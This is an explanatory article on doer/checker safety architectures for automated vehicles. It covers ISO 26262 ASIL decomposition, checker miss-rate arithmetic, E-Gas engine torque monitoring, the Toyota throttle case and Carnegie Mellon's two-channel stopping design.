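# Doer/checker architectures in automated driving and what they demand of the checker

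## The pattern and what automotive safety rules ask of each half

A doer/checker architecture splits a safety-related system into two parts. The doer computes what the system should do. The checker examines each of the doer's outputs before it takes effect, letting safe outputs through and commanding a safe action in place of unsafe ones. In an automated vehicle, the doer is usually the software that plans the driving, and it may be a neural network. Its output is a trajectory, which is the path the vehicle is to follow over the next few seconds, with its timing and speed. Older papers call the doer the actuator, the commander or the complex controller, and the checker the monitor, the guard or the safety gate.

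Engineers like the pattern because rigorous development is expensive. Software that can injure people needs exact requirements, reviews, and tests that trace back to every requirement, and nobody yet knows how to do all of this for neural networks. The reasoning is that if a checker stops the network's mistakes from affecting how the car drives, engineers can develop the network like ordinary commercial software and concentrate their rigour on the checker. This helps only if the checker is much simpler than the doer. That is plainly true for a motor that must stay off above a certain speed, but far less obvious for a car in city traffic, where safety depends on what everybody else is about to do.

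### One cycle of the pattern

The two parts go through the same cycle many times a second.

1. The doer reads the sensors and computes a trajectory.
2. The checker compares the trajectory with its own data on the vehicle and its surroundings and applies a test, for example whether the path comes too close to an obstacle.
3. If the trajectory passes, it goes on to the steering, brakes and motor.
4. If it fails, the checker withholds it and commands the safe action, such as braking to a stop. The aim is a safe state, a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable.

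The checker can make two kinds of error. A miss is an unsafe output that it accepts, and a false alarm is a safe output that it rejects. A checker that rejected every output would have no misses, but the car would never move. Designers therefore also care about permissiveness, the share of safe behaviour that the checker allows. Most of the difficulty is in keeping misses low and permissiveness high with a small checker.

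### What an ASIL measures

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who apply it list the hazards of a function and judge how badly each could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others could control the outcome. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). If the risk is low enough, the result is instead QM, for "quality management", meaning normal quality practice is enough. *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a guide from the engineering-tool maker Jama Software, lists the horn as A and power seat adjustment as QM.

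Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define an ASIL as the degree of rigour, in testing techniques, documentation and so on, that reduces the risk of a hazard to an acceptable level. Hardware at the higher levels must also meet numerical limits on failure rates. Software has no such limits, as Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*; the standard instead prescribes methods such as coding guidelines, static analysis and deliberate fault injection. Calling a software checker "ASIL D" therefore describes how it was built, not how often it fails.

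The rating applies to a function, and a component gets its rating from the functions it runs. In Jama Software's example, a car's heating system is rated QM for keeping the cabin comfortable but higher for defrosting the windscreen, because a driver who cannot see ahead is in danger. A component that runs several functions takes the highest rating among them, according to Favaro and Piovesan's *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (2011). If a single driving network did everything from choosing lanes to emergency braking, the whole network would therefore take the rating of its most dangerous function, very likely D.

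### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 allows a procedure called decomposition, in which engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to separate elements at lower or unequal ratings. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019), each requirement must achieve the safety goal by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise both elements inherit the original ASIL. Independence means that no fault in one element can spread to the other (a cascading failure) and that no single cause can make both fail (a common-cause failure).

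No Magic's *Cameo Safety and Reliability Analyzer 19.0 LTR SP3 Documentation*, an engineering tool manual, lists the permitted splits. The letter in brackets is the original rating.

| Original rating | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the two ratings in every split add up to the original rating. Decomposition leaves the safety requirement on the system unchanged and changes only how the two halves share it, so *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) is imprecise when it describes decomposition as a way of reducing overall system safety requirements.

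Favaro and Piovesan worked through a small ASIL D case in which a microprocessor reads several sensors and switches on an electric motor. The safety goal is to prevent unwanted activation of the motor, and the safe state is "motor off". A fault in any one of the sensors could violate the goal, so the sensors and software all inherit ASIL D. The hazard analysis then shows that unwanted activation is dangerous only above a certain vehicle speed, so the designers add a small separate element that reads the speed and disables the motor's driver circuit above that threshold. The added element takes ASIL D, and the microprocessor drops to QM.

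That added element can be very small. Favaro and Piovesan suggest a programmable gate array that is configured once, has its own clock and power supply, runs no operating system, and costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. It contains no software, so the software part of ISO 26262 does not apply to it. Running both halves as separate programs on one processor looked cheaper but failed the independence requirement, because the programs would have shared an operating system, memory and the arithmetic unit. The split does not relax the targets for random hardware failures, which stay at D for both halves, because decomposition mainly addresses systematic faults, meaning design mistakes.

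The other two splits also had problems. B plus B required two nearly equivalent processors running software developed by different methods, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. C plus A put the higher rating on the main processor, a counterintuitive choice that can make sense when the safety element is left over from an earlier design and too simple for anything more demanding.

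Doer/checker designs rely on a split that rates the doer QM and the checker D, so the checker has to meet the whole requirement alone. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies this rule to learned software: given an independent monitor, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related, and the monitor takes over the component's original ASIL. The engineer sakurai, who wrote the post *ASILデコンポジション (2)* (2018), explained to a reader in the comments that a main controller (the doer) rated QM(D) keeps its ASIL D targets for random hardware failures but has no safety requirement against systematic ones. The reader noted that when both halves have an ASIL, each can detect faults and bring the system to its safe state, but in the QM split only the checker can. Sakurai saw no conflict with ISO 26262, which does not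 mandate a redundant architecture.

Nothing then backs up the checker, so a design mistake in it leaves the system unprotected, just as the same mistake would in an undivided ASIL D controller. The split means less work only because the component that has to be right is smaller.

Favaro and Piovesan's checker could be tiny because a blanket prohibition was acceptable. Nobody needs that motor above the threshold speed, so the checker never has to judge whether the doer had a good reason to start it. A checker for a whole car can't work this way, because it can't simply forbid the car to move.

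### Koopman and Wagner's case for using the pattern with machine learning

Learned software fits ISO 26262 badly, and the first problem is specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that the standard assumes complete safety requirements against which engineers can verify each step of the design. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian. A training set is no substitute because it is a finite list of examples, while a specification covers every possible input.

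Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends would still apply, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each group still applies. With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, only about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, while the testing methods are hardly affected. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still found that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

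Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, listed five features of automated vehicles that strain the usual development process: no driver to fall back on, complex requirements, non-deterministic algorithms, learning from examples, and the need to keep operating after a fault. Certifying the driving algorithms themselves seemed very hard to them, but designing the system so that existing software-safety methods would suffice seemed achievable. One of the main ways they proposed to do this was the monitor/actuator pair, their name for doer and checker.

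Their proposal divides the requirements as well as the components. The doer gets the functional requirements, such as reaching the destination, merging smoothly and picking a sensible gap, at a low ASIL. The checker gets a separate set of pure safety requirements at a high ASIL, for instance that the vehicle must never follow a path through space that something else occupies. This partly answers Salay and Czarnecki's objection. If the doer carries no safety requirements, it matters much less that nobody can write a full specification of good driving, although somebody must still write a complete list of safety requirements for the checker.

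The difficulty remains, though, because the checker needs to know what is around the vehicle. It depends on perception, the software that turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, which is the hardest part to specify completely. The National Academies describe the same problem in another component, the detector that decides whether a vehicle is still within the conditions it was designed for. If that detector relies on a learned component that makes errors, it will make errors too. The same applies to a checker that takes its list of obstacles from a neural network.

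According to Koopman and Wagner, the high rating also requires engineers to make sure that hidden faults in the checker are detected. A checker that has failed silently looks the same from the outside as one that has found no problem. The car drives on as usual, and the checker doesn't block the next unsafe output.

### Three demands on the checker

The bargain holds if the checker meets three demands.

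The checker first needs a complete definition of what is unsafe. The vehicle will carry out any unsafe command the checker has no test for, and if the doer is rated QM, nothing else will stop it.

It also needs a safe action that is always available, because the car must still do something after a trajectory is rejected. In the motor example, the safe action is to cut the current, which works at any moment. Many older systems could likewise be fail-silent, meaning that they stop producing output when they detect a fault. If an automated car did this at motorway speed, nothing would be steering it, so at least part of the system has to be fail-operational and continue to work after the fault, perhaps in reduced form. The checker must also reject a bad trajectory while the car still has room to stop. Carnegie Mellon's Simplex architecture, which keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take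 over from a complex one, is an early way of keeping a safe action available.

Developers must build the checker to the highest rating the original requirement carried. For most of what an automated vehicle does, that probably means ASIL D, independence from the doer, and detection of hidden faults.

These demands conflict. A more complete definition of unsafe behavior requires more code and more sensor data in the part that has to be ASIL D, and so does a more capable safe action. A checker could meet all three demands and still offer little advantage if it were nearly as complex as the doer.

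### How often the checker may miss

The basic arithmetic is a single multiplication:

accidents let through per hour = unsafe doer outputs per hour × fraction that the checker misses

The formula counts every unsafe output that gets through as an accident, which overstates the risk because other road users often brake or swerve in time. But it also assumes that the safe action always works, which makes the risk look lower than it is.

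If the doer produces one unsafe output per 100 hours of driving and the target is one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ hours, the checker may miss at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ of the unsafe outputs, or one in ten million. A doer ten times better would relax this limit to one in a million. But a QM rating provides no safety evidence for the doer's failure rate, so a designer who counts on the better figure is still relying on the doer for safety.

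Road testing cannot establish a fraction that small. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than one in ten million unsafe outputs, engineers would need to see it catch about 30 million without a miss. A doer that produces one unsafe output per 100 hours would take three billion hours to supply them, as long as it would take to demonstrate the accident target by driving the whole system and counting accidents. The checker is therefore worth adding only if engineers can gain confidence in it another way. It may be small enough for them to analyse exhaustively, or they may feed it unsafe outputs on purpose. Koopman and Wagner recommend fault injection as a more efficient way to test rare cases.

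A fault that affects both the doer and the checker can invalidate this figure. The relevant miss rate is the fraction of this particular doer's wrong outputs that the checker fails to catch. Suppose one in a hundred of those outputs comes from a camera fault that also blinds the checker. The checker then misses at least one in a hundred, however good its logic, and the accident rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one accident per 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the target.

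The condition about hidden faults can also be quantified. If a checker fails silently once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, each fault must be detected within 36 seconds on average to keep the checker out of action no more than one ten-millionth of the time. An annual self-test would be far too infrequent, and even 36-second detection would use up the entire allowance for misses.

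### The malicious-doer test

This arithmetic requires a figure for how often the doer fails. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, suggest a thought experiment that requires no figures. In it, the doer, together with every sensor and actuator that the designers have labelled "not safety-related", knows the full design and tries to cause harm in the worst way possible. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-relevant and needs development at a correspondingly high level. Anyone who argues that such an outcome is unlikely in practice needs strong evidence.

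Designers treat the planning software as if it were malicious because a QM component comes without evidence of how it fails. They therefore cannot rule out a failure that happens to hit the one gap in the checker.

Favaro and Piovesan's motor passes, at least for its single safety goal. The separate safety element reads the speed itself and can disable the driver circuit however badly the microprocessor behaves. The design would fail if the safety element got the speed reading from the microprocessor instead, because a malicious microprocessor would falsely report that the vehicle was standing still.

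A checker that covers only some hazards also fails to justify a QM rating for the doer. If the checker monitors only the distance to the vehicle ahead, a malicious doer could keep a perfect distance and still drive through a red light. Koopman, Kane and Black list this among the common pitfalls, since such a design implicitly relies on the doer not having certain classes of defect, including mistakes in its requirements. The partial checker is still worth having because it prevents rear-end collisions.

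A design that lets the doer overrule the checker fails outright, but some designs fail in a less visible way. In one common scheme, the safety layer monitors a heartbeat, a regular signal that the doer is running, instead of checking the doer's output, and relies on the doer to diagnose its own faults. Koopman, Kane and Black observe that a timer in the doer's computer can keep producing the heartbeat after much of the driving software has crashed or begun to give wrong results. A health check is little better, because it shows at most that the doer is working as designed, and nobody has verified the design to the level that safety requires.

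Designers are tempted to build in such an override when the checker is not permissive enough. To keep its computations simple, a checker might leave a wide margin around every obstacle, so the car takes longer routes or avoids an alley it could just fit through. According to Koopman, Kane and Black, a simple checker tends to forbid safe actions, but making it more permissive adds complexity, which enlarges the share of the system that engineers must develop with high integrity.

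### Where the standards stand

ISO 26262 covers only part of the problem. Its decomposition rules are in Part 9 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), whose scope excludes a system's nominal performance. A network that runs exactly as trained and mistakes a cyclist for a shadow has not malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The same gap applies to checkers. Developing a checker to ASIL D gives good grounds for believing that it implements its rule faithfully, but not that the rule is sufficient.

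Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a cross-industry technical report whose scope, as listed in ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), includes using non-AI safety functions to ensure the safety of AI-controlled equipment, which is the idea behind the doer/checker pattern. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) presents the architectural patterns from a late draft of the report. One of them backs up the learned component with a non-AI function, which may perform worse than the AI and can be as little as a "fail-safe null action". Doing nothing is a safe action for a factory robot but often not for a car in moving traffic.

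ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. According to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, it treats the selection of architectural measures as one step in developing an AI system, alongside deriving its safety requirements and verifying it. Scholz and colleagues say ISO/PAS 8800 mainly concerns the data, the properties an AI component should have (such as robustness) and the argument that the result is safe. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the automated driving system as a whole.

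UL 4600, by contrast, covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, third edition, 2023). *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessor examines the safety case and that the standard is designed not to lock in any particular technology. A manufacturer may therefore base its safety case on a checker, but it has to argue that the checker is good enough.

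A new edition of ISO 26262 is in development but not close to release. Work on the next Part 9 began in October 2024, according to the project record for DIN's *Road vehicles*, and the comment period on the second working draft of Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* closed on March 3, 2026. Committee and public drafts normally follow the working drafts. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast a release in 2027 at the earliest, with AI among the topics, and that date now looks ambitious. The 2018 rules on decomposition remain in force until the new edition appears.

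## Engine torque monitoring: a checker with one quantity to check

Carmakers built doer/checker pairs long before anyone proposed them for automated driving. In the 1990s they began to replace the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a computer and a small motor. A software fault could then open the throttle without the driver touching the pedal, so the engine computer needed a monitor.

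Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared their monitors, found them nearly alike, and merged them into a shared document, the *Standardized E-Gas Monitoring Concept for Gasoline and Diesel Engine Control Units*, which suppliers can also use without patent concerns. ("E-Gas" is German shorthand for an electronic accelerator.) Whiteberry's *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's summary, lists the shared document's 17 design principles, one of which is that monitoring functions should be "easy and manageable".

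The document covers a passenger car in which a combustion engine is the only source of driving torque. Its hazard analysis leads to four safety goals, as Whiteberry sets out. Preventing unintended acceleration is rated ASIL B. The other three goals concern missing acceleration, unintended deceleration and missing deceleration, and all are rated QM, so the monitoring concept serves only the goal of preventing unintended acceleration.

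### Three levels on one processor

Level 1 is the doer. It reads the pedal, calculates how much torque the engine should produce, and commands the throttle, fuel and ignition to match. It also runs routine diagnostics on its sensors and actuators.

Level 2, the checker, calculates the most torque that the current pedal position permits, estimates the torque the engine is producing, and compares the two. With the pedal released, the permitted driving torque is zero or less, and it rises as the driver presses down. The estimate can be based on measurements such as the mass of air entering the engine. *E-GAS Monitoring Concept 의 ISO 26262* (멘토_, 2022) gives two possible causes of unintended acceleration in such a car. Either level 1 commands the wrong torque, or it commands the right torque and the engine delivers something else. Comparing the pedal position with the delivered torque catches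 both. Developers have to write level 2 independently of level 1 so that one design mistake does not appear in both levels.

Level 3 checks the main processor. According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's guide to the design, a physically separate monitoring chip sends the processor questions, and the processor has to compute the right answers. Level 3 also tests the memory at start-up and checks that the level 2 routines run in the right order. If the answers are wrong, the chip can shut down the outputs independently of the processor.

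The ASIL B rating applies to the safety goal. Under the decomposition rules, the split that fits this design assigns QM(B) to level 1 and B(B) to level 2. Level 3 needs the same integrity as level 2, because level 2's comparison is unreliable if the processor running it miscalculates.

Levels 1 and 2 normally share that processor, which Favaro and Piovesan rejected for their ASIL D motor. The E-Gas concept allows sharing only if no fault in level 1 or in the hardware can affect level 2 undetected. Level 3 detects many of the hardware faults. It is less effective at detecting a level 1 program that overwrites level 2's data, because the processor could still answer every level 3 question correctly. Keeping level 1 out of level 2's memory requires separate protection.

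Level 3 alone would not be enough either. In *Electric Throttle Control*, Mauser and Thurner studied a design in which two processors test each other by executing representative instructions. They assumed the control software was correct and considered only hardware faults. A healthy processor running a faulty program would pass such tests, and level 2 is meant to catch that case.

### From a wrong command to a power cut

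Suppose a driver is driving at 50 km/h in third gear with the accelerator lightly pressed, which calls for 40 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. The numbers are invented, but the sequence follows the E-Gas concept.

1. A corrupted value in level 1 raises the torque command to 190 Nm. The throttle opens and the engine delivers it.
2. Level 2 reads the two pedal sensors, confirms that they agree, and calculates a limit of 70 Nm, made up of the driver's 40 Nm and a tolerance of 30 Nm.
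3. It estimates the real torque at 190 Nm, which is 120 Nm over the limit.
4. A single bad comparison might be noise, so level 2 records an "assumed defect" and keeps comparing. After 300 milliseconds the excess is still there, and the defect counts as confirmed.
5. Level 2 cuts the fuel and switches off the power to the throttle motor, and a spring pulls the throttle back towards closed. The driver still has the steering and brakes.

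If the processor is too damaged to carry out the last step, it will also fail to answer the monitoring chip, which then cuts the power itself.

The time limit matters because the car accelerates until the cut. With an overall gear ratio of 5, wheels of 0.3 m radius and a mass of 1,500 kg, the extra 150 Nm pushes the car with 150 × 5 ÷ 0.3 = 2,500 newtons, an acceleration of about 1.7 m/s². After 300 milliseconds the car is going 1.8 km/h too fast, and after a second it would be going 6 km/h too fast.

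The E-Gas safety goal requires a controllable, safe state within an "appropriate" fault tolerance time, which depends on the vehicle. For comparison, the US throttle standard gives light vehicles one second for the throttle to return to idle in normal temperatures (Federal Register, 2002). Electric motors build torque faster than engines, and Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller* documentation assumes that an electric drive has at most 60 milliseconds to deal with unwanted torque.

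The tolerance in step 2 deliberately lets small torque errors through. An error of 25 Nm would never trip the checker, but it would add less than 0.3 m/s² of acceleration, and a driver would ease off the pedal to compensate. Without the tolerance, ordinary estimation errors would keep causing the checker to cut the power.

The E-Gas principles call for staged reactions and permit stopping the engine only when no other controllable reaction is available. Saab's *Safety-related torque limitation, 7x* describes a milder reaction, in which the engine computer caps torque at 170 or 140 Nm, depending on the throttle fault.

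### Why the bargain works here

Of the three demands on a checker, a complete definition of "unsafe" is usually the hardest to meet. In engine torque monitoring, "unsafe" simply means that delivered torque exceeds permitted torque. The checker needs no information about the road, because the driver has already looked at the road and decided how far to press the pedal.

The safe action is to cut fuel, which needs no planning and is therefore available at any moment. The car then coasts, which is acceptable only because a person is there to steer it to the roadside. *EGAS Architecture Concept* calls the design good for ASIL B and below. For systems that must keep operating after a fault, including automated driving, it suggests looking to avionics.

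If the ASIL B rating is right, the development burden is also lighter than for ASIL D. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2019) analysed hybrid cars for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* and rated uncontrolled propulsion ASIL D. They also rated loss of propulsion power or stalling ASIL D, whereas the E-Gas document rates missing acceleration QM. If they are right, a false alarm from the torque monitor can be as dangerous as a missed fault, and cutting the power is not automatically safe.

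The vehicles differ, which may explain part of the gap. But Becker and colleagues also found that ratings can vary between analysts when objective data are lacking, and no public statistics exist on how well drivers control such situations. The E-Gas ratings make most sense if drivers nearly always cope with a car that has lost power. That is plausible for a slow car on an empty road, but much less so for one halfway through overtaking.

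Principle 15 is to test the redundant shutoff paths in every driving cycle, meaning each time someone uses the car. If a path fails silently once in 100,000 hours and a typical drive lasts an hour, a fault goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, and the path is unavailable for five millionths of driving time. That is 50 times the allowance calculated earlier for a driverless car. It is acceptable for an engine monitor because the driver can still brake.

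### How level 2 grew

The basic comparison in level 2 has stayed the same since the 1990s, but the two numbers it compares have become much harder to calculate.

Hybrid drives broke the assumption of a single torque source. *Vehicle torque monitoring system* (Jankovic and Zaremba, 2007), a Ford patent, describes a local monitor for a power source, with its own countermeasures, and a second monitor for the torque of the whole vehicle. Becker and colleagues found 139 possible malfunctions across 20 functions of the accelerator system in a series hybrid, where only an electric motor drives the wheels, and 252 across 35 in a series-parallel hybrid, which combines an engine with two motors. They produced 260 example safety requirements for three hybrid layouts and warned that driver assistance could add more. These figures measure how much engineers have to consider rather than the amount of monitor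 code, but the code has to grow with them.

Estimating torque also took more modelling. *Research on Torque Management Safety Monitoring Control for Hybrid Vehicles* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a prediction of engine torque from the angular acceleration of the crankshaft. A patent abstract, *System and method for monitoring torque in a hybrid electric vehicle* (DRIVE, 2026), describes a monitor that adds a compensation value to the requested torque to avoid false alarms, then compares the result with the sum of the commands to all the power sources. A large compensation value would let real faults through, so the method caps it with another limit, set for the whole vehicle.

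Driver assistance changes how the permitted torque is set. Under cruise control the driver's foot is off the pedal, so the original rule would permit no driving torque. The E-Gas concept makes the sender of an external torque request responsible for its content, and the engine computer checks only that the message arrived intact and up to date. This keeps level 2 small by leaving the safety of the request to the cruise control. The patent application *Techniques for Monitoring Powertrain Cruise Control Propulsive Torque in Electrified Vehicles* (2021) instead includes the state and gradient of the road in the monitoring scheme. No torque monitor can determine whether it is safe for an adaptive system that follows traffic to speed up, given the car ahead.

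The checker also depends, less visibly, on calibration. It looks up the permitted torque for each pedal position in a table that engineers tune for a particular engine, and if the table is wrong, the checker fails even when its code is correct. Bosch Motorsport's *Prepare Data Base*, a manual for racing engine computers, makes the customer responsible for activating the throttle diagnostics and setting their parameters correctly, and warns that safety cannot otherwise be ensured. High-integrity development therefore has to cover the data as well as the code.

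Testing has also grown. Jung, Friedrich and Georges (2015), describing work on hybrid drives at Siemens, discuss how difficult it is to test a large number of fault monitors efficiently. Their heading for the problem translates as "In the complexity trap". *Method and device for monitoring a functional capacity of an engine controller*, a patent by Gmehlich, Mueller and Pitzal, adds a check on the checker itself by running the torque-monitoring program on several execution units and comparing their outputs.

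Level 2 has grown, but it is probably still much simpler than the engine control it monitors. *Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2012) reports first measurements in which an electric car's torque monitor reacted fast enough to keep unintended torque controllable. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2022) still recommends the E-Gas concept as a well-trusted architecture for other applications where it fits. Level 2 was simplest, though, when the driver used the accelerator pedal to decide how much acceleration was safe, which is a hard question.

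### Toyota's throttle: fail-safes inside the doer

Toyota's electronic throttle shows what can go wrong when checking functions are present but poorly separated from the doer. In 2007 a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout crashed at the end of an off-ramp in Oklahoma, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In October 2013 a jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. According to Safety Research and Strategies (2013), a firm that investigates vehicle defects, the plaintiffs' lawyer later said the verdict rested partly on skid marks on the ramp, which suggested that Bookout had been braking.

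The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had examined the source code. *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) summarises the testimony. The Camry's engine computer had five fail-safe modes: three let the car limp home on reduced power, one limited engine speed, and one shut the engine down. A single software task handled all five, and Barr testified that it also calculated the throttle position.

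Barr's theory of the crash was that corrupted memory had stopped this task. The throttle would then stay where the last command had put it, and the software meant to detect the fault would have stopped too. Tests on a vehicle confirmed that stopping one task led to loss of throttle control. They also indicated that a driver who was already braking might have to release the brake completely before the car would stop accelerating, which a frightened driver is unlikely to do.

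Two other protections could have caught a dead task. One was the watchdog, a timer that resets the processor unless the software keeps sending it a signal. In the Camry, a timer routine sent that signal and kept running after major tasks had died, which is the heartbeat mistake that Koopman, Kane and Black later listed among their pitfalls. The other protection was a second chip that monitored the main processor. In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, Koopman (2014) objected that the signals from both pedal sensors passed through one converter on that chip. The car had two sensors so that each could expose a fault in the other, but a fault in the shared converter could falsify both readings together.

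According to Barr, this design failed when the doer merely stopped, which is a far easier case for a checker than a malicious doer. An E-Gas level 2 would probably have caught the fault, since it calculates the permitted torque separately. If level 2 had stopped as well, level 3 should have triggered the shutdown, because it checks level 2's program flow.

Much of the evidence concerned how Toyota had developed the software, which is what an integrity level measures. Barr counted some 11,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored above 100 on a standard measure of branching, on which anything above 50 is considered untestable. Toyota had estimated that the program used 41% of its stack, a region of working memory, while Barr put the figure at 94% before allowing for functions that call themselves. Barr also found no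 system for tracking bugs. This evidence does not prove that a particular fault occurred, but it leaves very little reason to trust the fail-safes, which shared the program and its weaknesses with the throttle control.

Koopman testified for the plaintiffs too, and says so in the slides. A reviewer of the trial materials criticized the testimony in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), concluding that convincing-sounding technical arguments had led the jury to an "apparently incorrect conclusion". The reviewer disclosed that several carmakers had hired their company after the review.

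### What NASA found

NASA's engineers had studied the same throttle system two years before the trial, at NHTSA's request. They analysed the 2005 Camry's source code with automated tools and models, and tested hardware from cars whose owners had complained. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* reported no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings behind the most dangerous incidents. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) concluded that the known causes were mechanical, namely floor mats that trapped the pedal and pedals that stuck. NHTSA thought many of the drivers in the remaining incidents had pressed the wrong pedal.

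NASA diagrammed possible failures in each part of the system and resolved most of them by analysis or test. Its engineers found that two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, with resistances in a narrow range, could imitate a valid pedal signal. They expected such faults to leave traces in warranty records, but the records showed little sign of them. Safety Research and Strategies' *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the National* (2011) argued that NASA's results exposed important design weaknesses, including the pedal sensors and tin whiskers, hair-thin metal growths that can cause short circuits.

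NASA said that the system was too complex to prove that the electronics could not cause unintended acceleration, and that the lack of proof that they had caused it did not clear them. Its engineers also believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct its own errors. Barr testified that it could not, which makes the kind of corruption in his theory more likely than NASA would have assumed.

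The two sets of findings conflict less than the courtroom dispute suggests. NASA looked for a fault that explained the reported incidents and did not find one. Because a task can die without leaving a fault code, Barr could show only that this fault was possible and fitted the evidence, not that it had occurred in Bookout's car. No one has proven that Toyota's software ever caused a crash. Koopman asked instead whether the design and the development process gave good grounds for ruling out such a fault. Judging by the evidence about the shared task and the watchdog, they did not.

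Koopman's question is the relevant one for anyone building a checker. A regulator needs evidence of a defect before ordering a recall, but a developer who claims high integrity has to show that a dead or faulty doer cannot disable the checker. NASA's failure to find a cause after months of expert work would not have been enough to show this.

As a further safeguard, NHTSA's 2012 proposal *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* would have required a brake-throttle override, which lets the driver overrule the accelerator by pressing the brake pedal. This would have given the driver a simple way to trigger the safe action, but if the override ran in the same task as the throttle control, a failure of that task would disable both.

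## Carnegie Mellon's two-channel design: supplying a checked safe action

When an E-Gas engine monitor cuts the power, the driver steers the coasting car to the roadside. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so it needs more than a doer/checker pair that outputs nothing when the checker rejects a trajectory.

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, warn that braking to a stop in lane, the obvious safe action, can be very risky in some places, such as a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, relate what the system must do to the standard levels of driving automation. Up to level 2 a person supervises the driving, so a fail-safe system is enough. Such a system may do nothing, but any action it takes must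 be correct. From level 3 the system itself watches the road and must respond correctly in every situation, so it has to be fail-operational. From level 4 it must also be able to reach a safe state without human help, for instance by pulling over.

Aniculaesei and colleagues' own parcel-delivery design still relies on a person. Its monitor brakes the vehicle if the lidar detects an obstacle in a zone based on the vehicle's braking path, or if the camera image is too blurred. Only a human safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote control centre, can release the brake, and the onboard checker stays small because that person handles the recovery.

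### Simplex and its untested backup

The Simplex architecture recovers automatically. Its decision logic switches from the complex controller to a simple, trusted one when the complex one is about to cause an unsafe state. Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, and Crenshaw (2008) explains it as a way to gain the features of one algorithm while keeping the safety of another. In slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo justifies the design on the grounds that reliability depends more on having a simple, dependable core than on how different the parts are.

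In an automated car, the complex controller would be an ordinary path planner and the simple one would bring the car to a controlled stop. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent assigned to Carnegie Mellon, count two doers but one checker, the decision logic, which checks only the complex controller. Engineers therefore have to build the simple controller to high integrity and make it fail-operational, because once it takes over, the car has no other way to make a controlled stop.

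That standard is hard to meet for a controller that must reach the roadside while avoiding any obstacles in the way. Koopman and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can build such a planner to the required standard. Installing a second copy of the main planner wouldn't help, since both copies would fail on the same software defect. Writing two different planners would at least double the cost, and perhaps nobody knows how to write even one to high integrity.

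### Two doers, each with its own checker

The patent's solution is to check the backup too, so both planners can be low-integrity software that fails in any way, even maliciously.

The primary planner produces the normal driving path. In the patent's example, it uses a randomised search to build the path from left arcs, right arcs and straight lines, so that a car can follow it.

The primary channel's checker, the primary safety gate, tests whether the path avoids obstacles and is physically possible for the car, and whether it stays inside a "permissive envelope", a set of limits supplied by the backup channel. If the path fails either test, the gate sends nothing on.

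The backup planner (the patent calls it the "safing" planner) searches for a way to stop the car. It starts a new search whenever the map or the car's state changes, so that a plan is ready in advance. It first tries to plan a stop at the side of the road under maximum braking. If that is impossible, it looks for a safe stop that departs as little as possible from the original path, then allows larger and larger changes of heading until it finds a safe path or reaches the steering limit.

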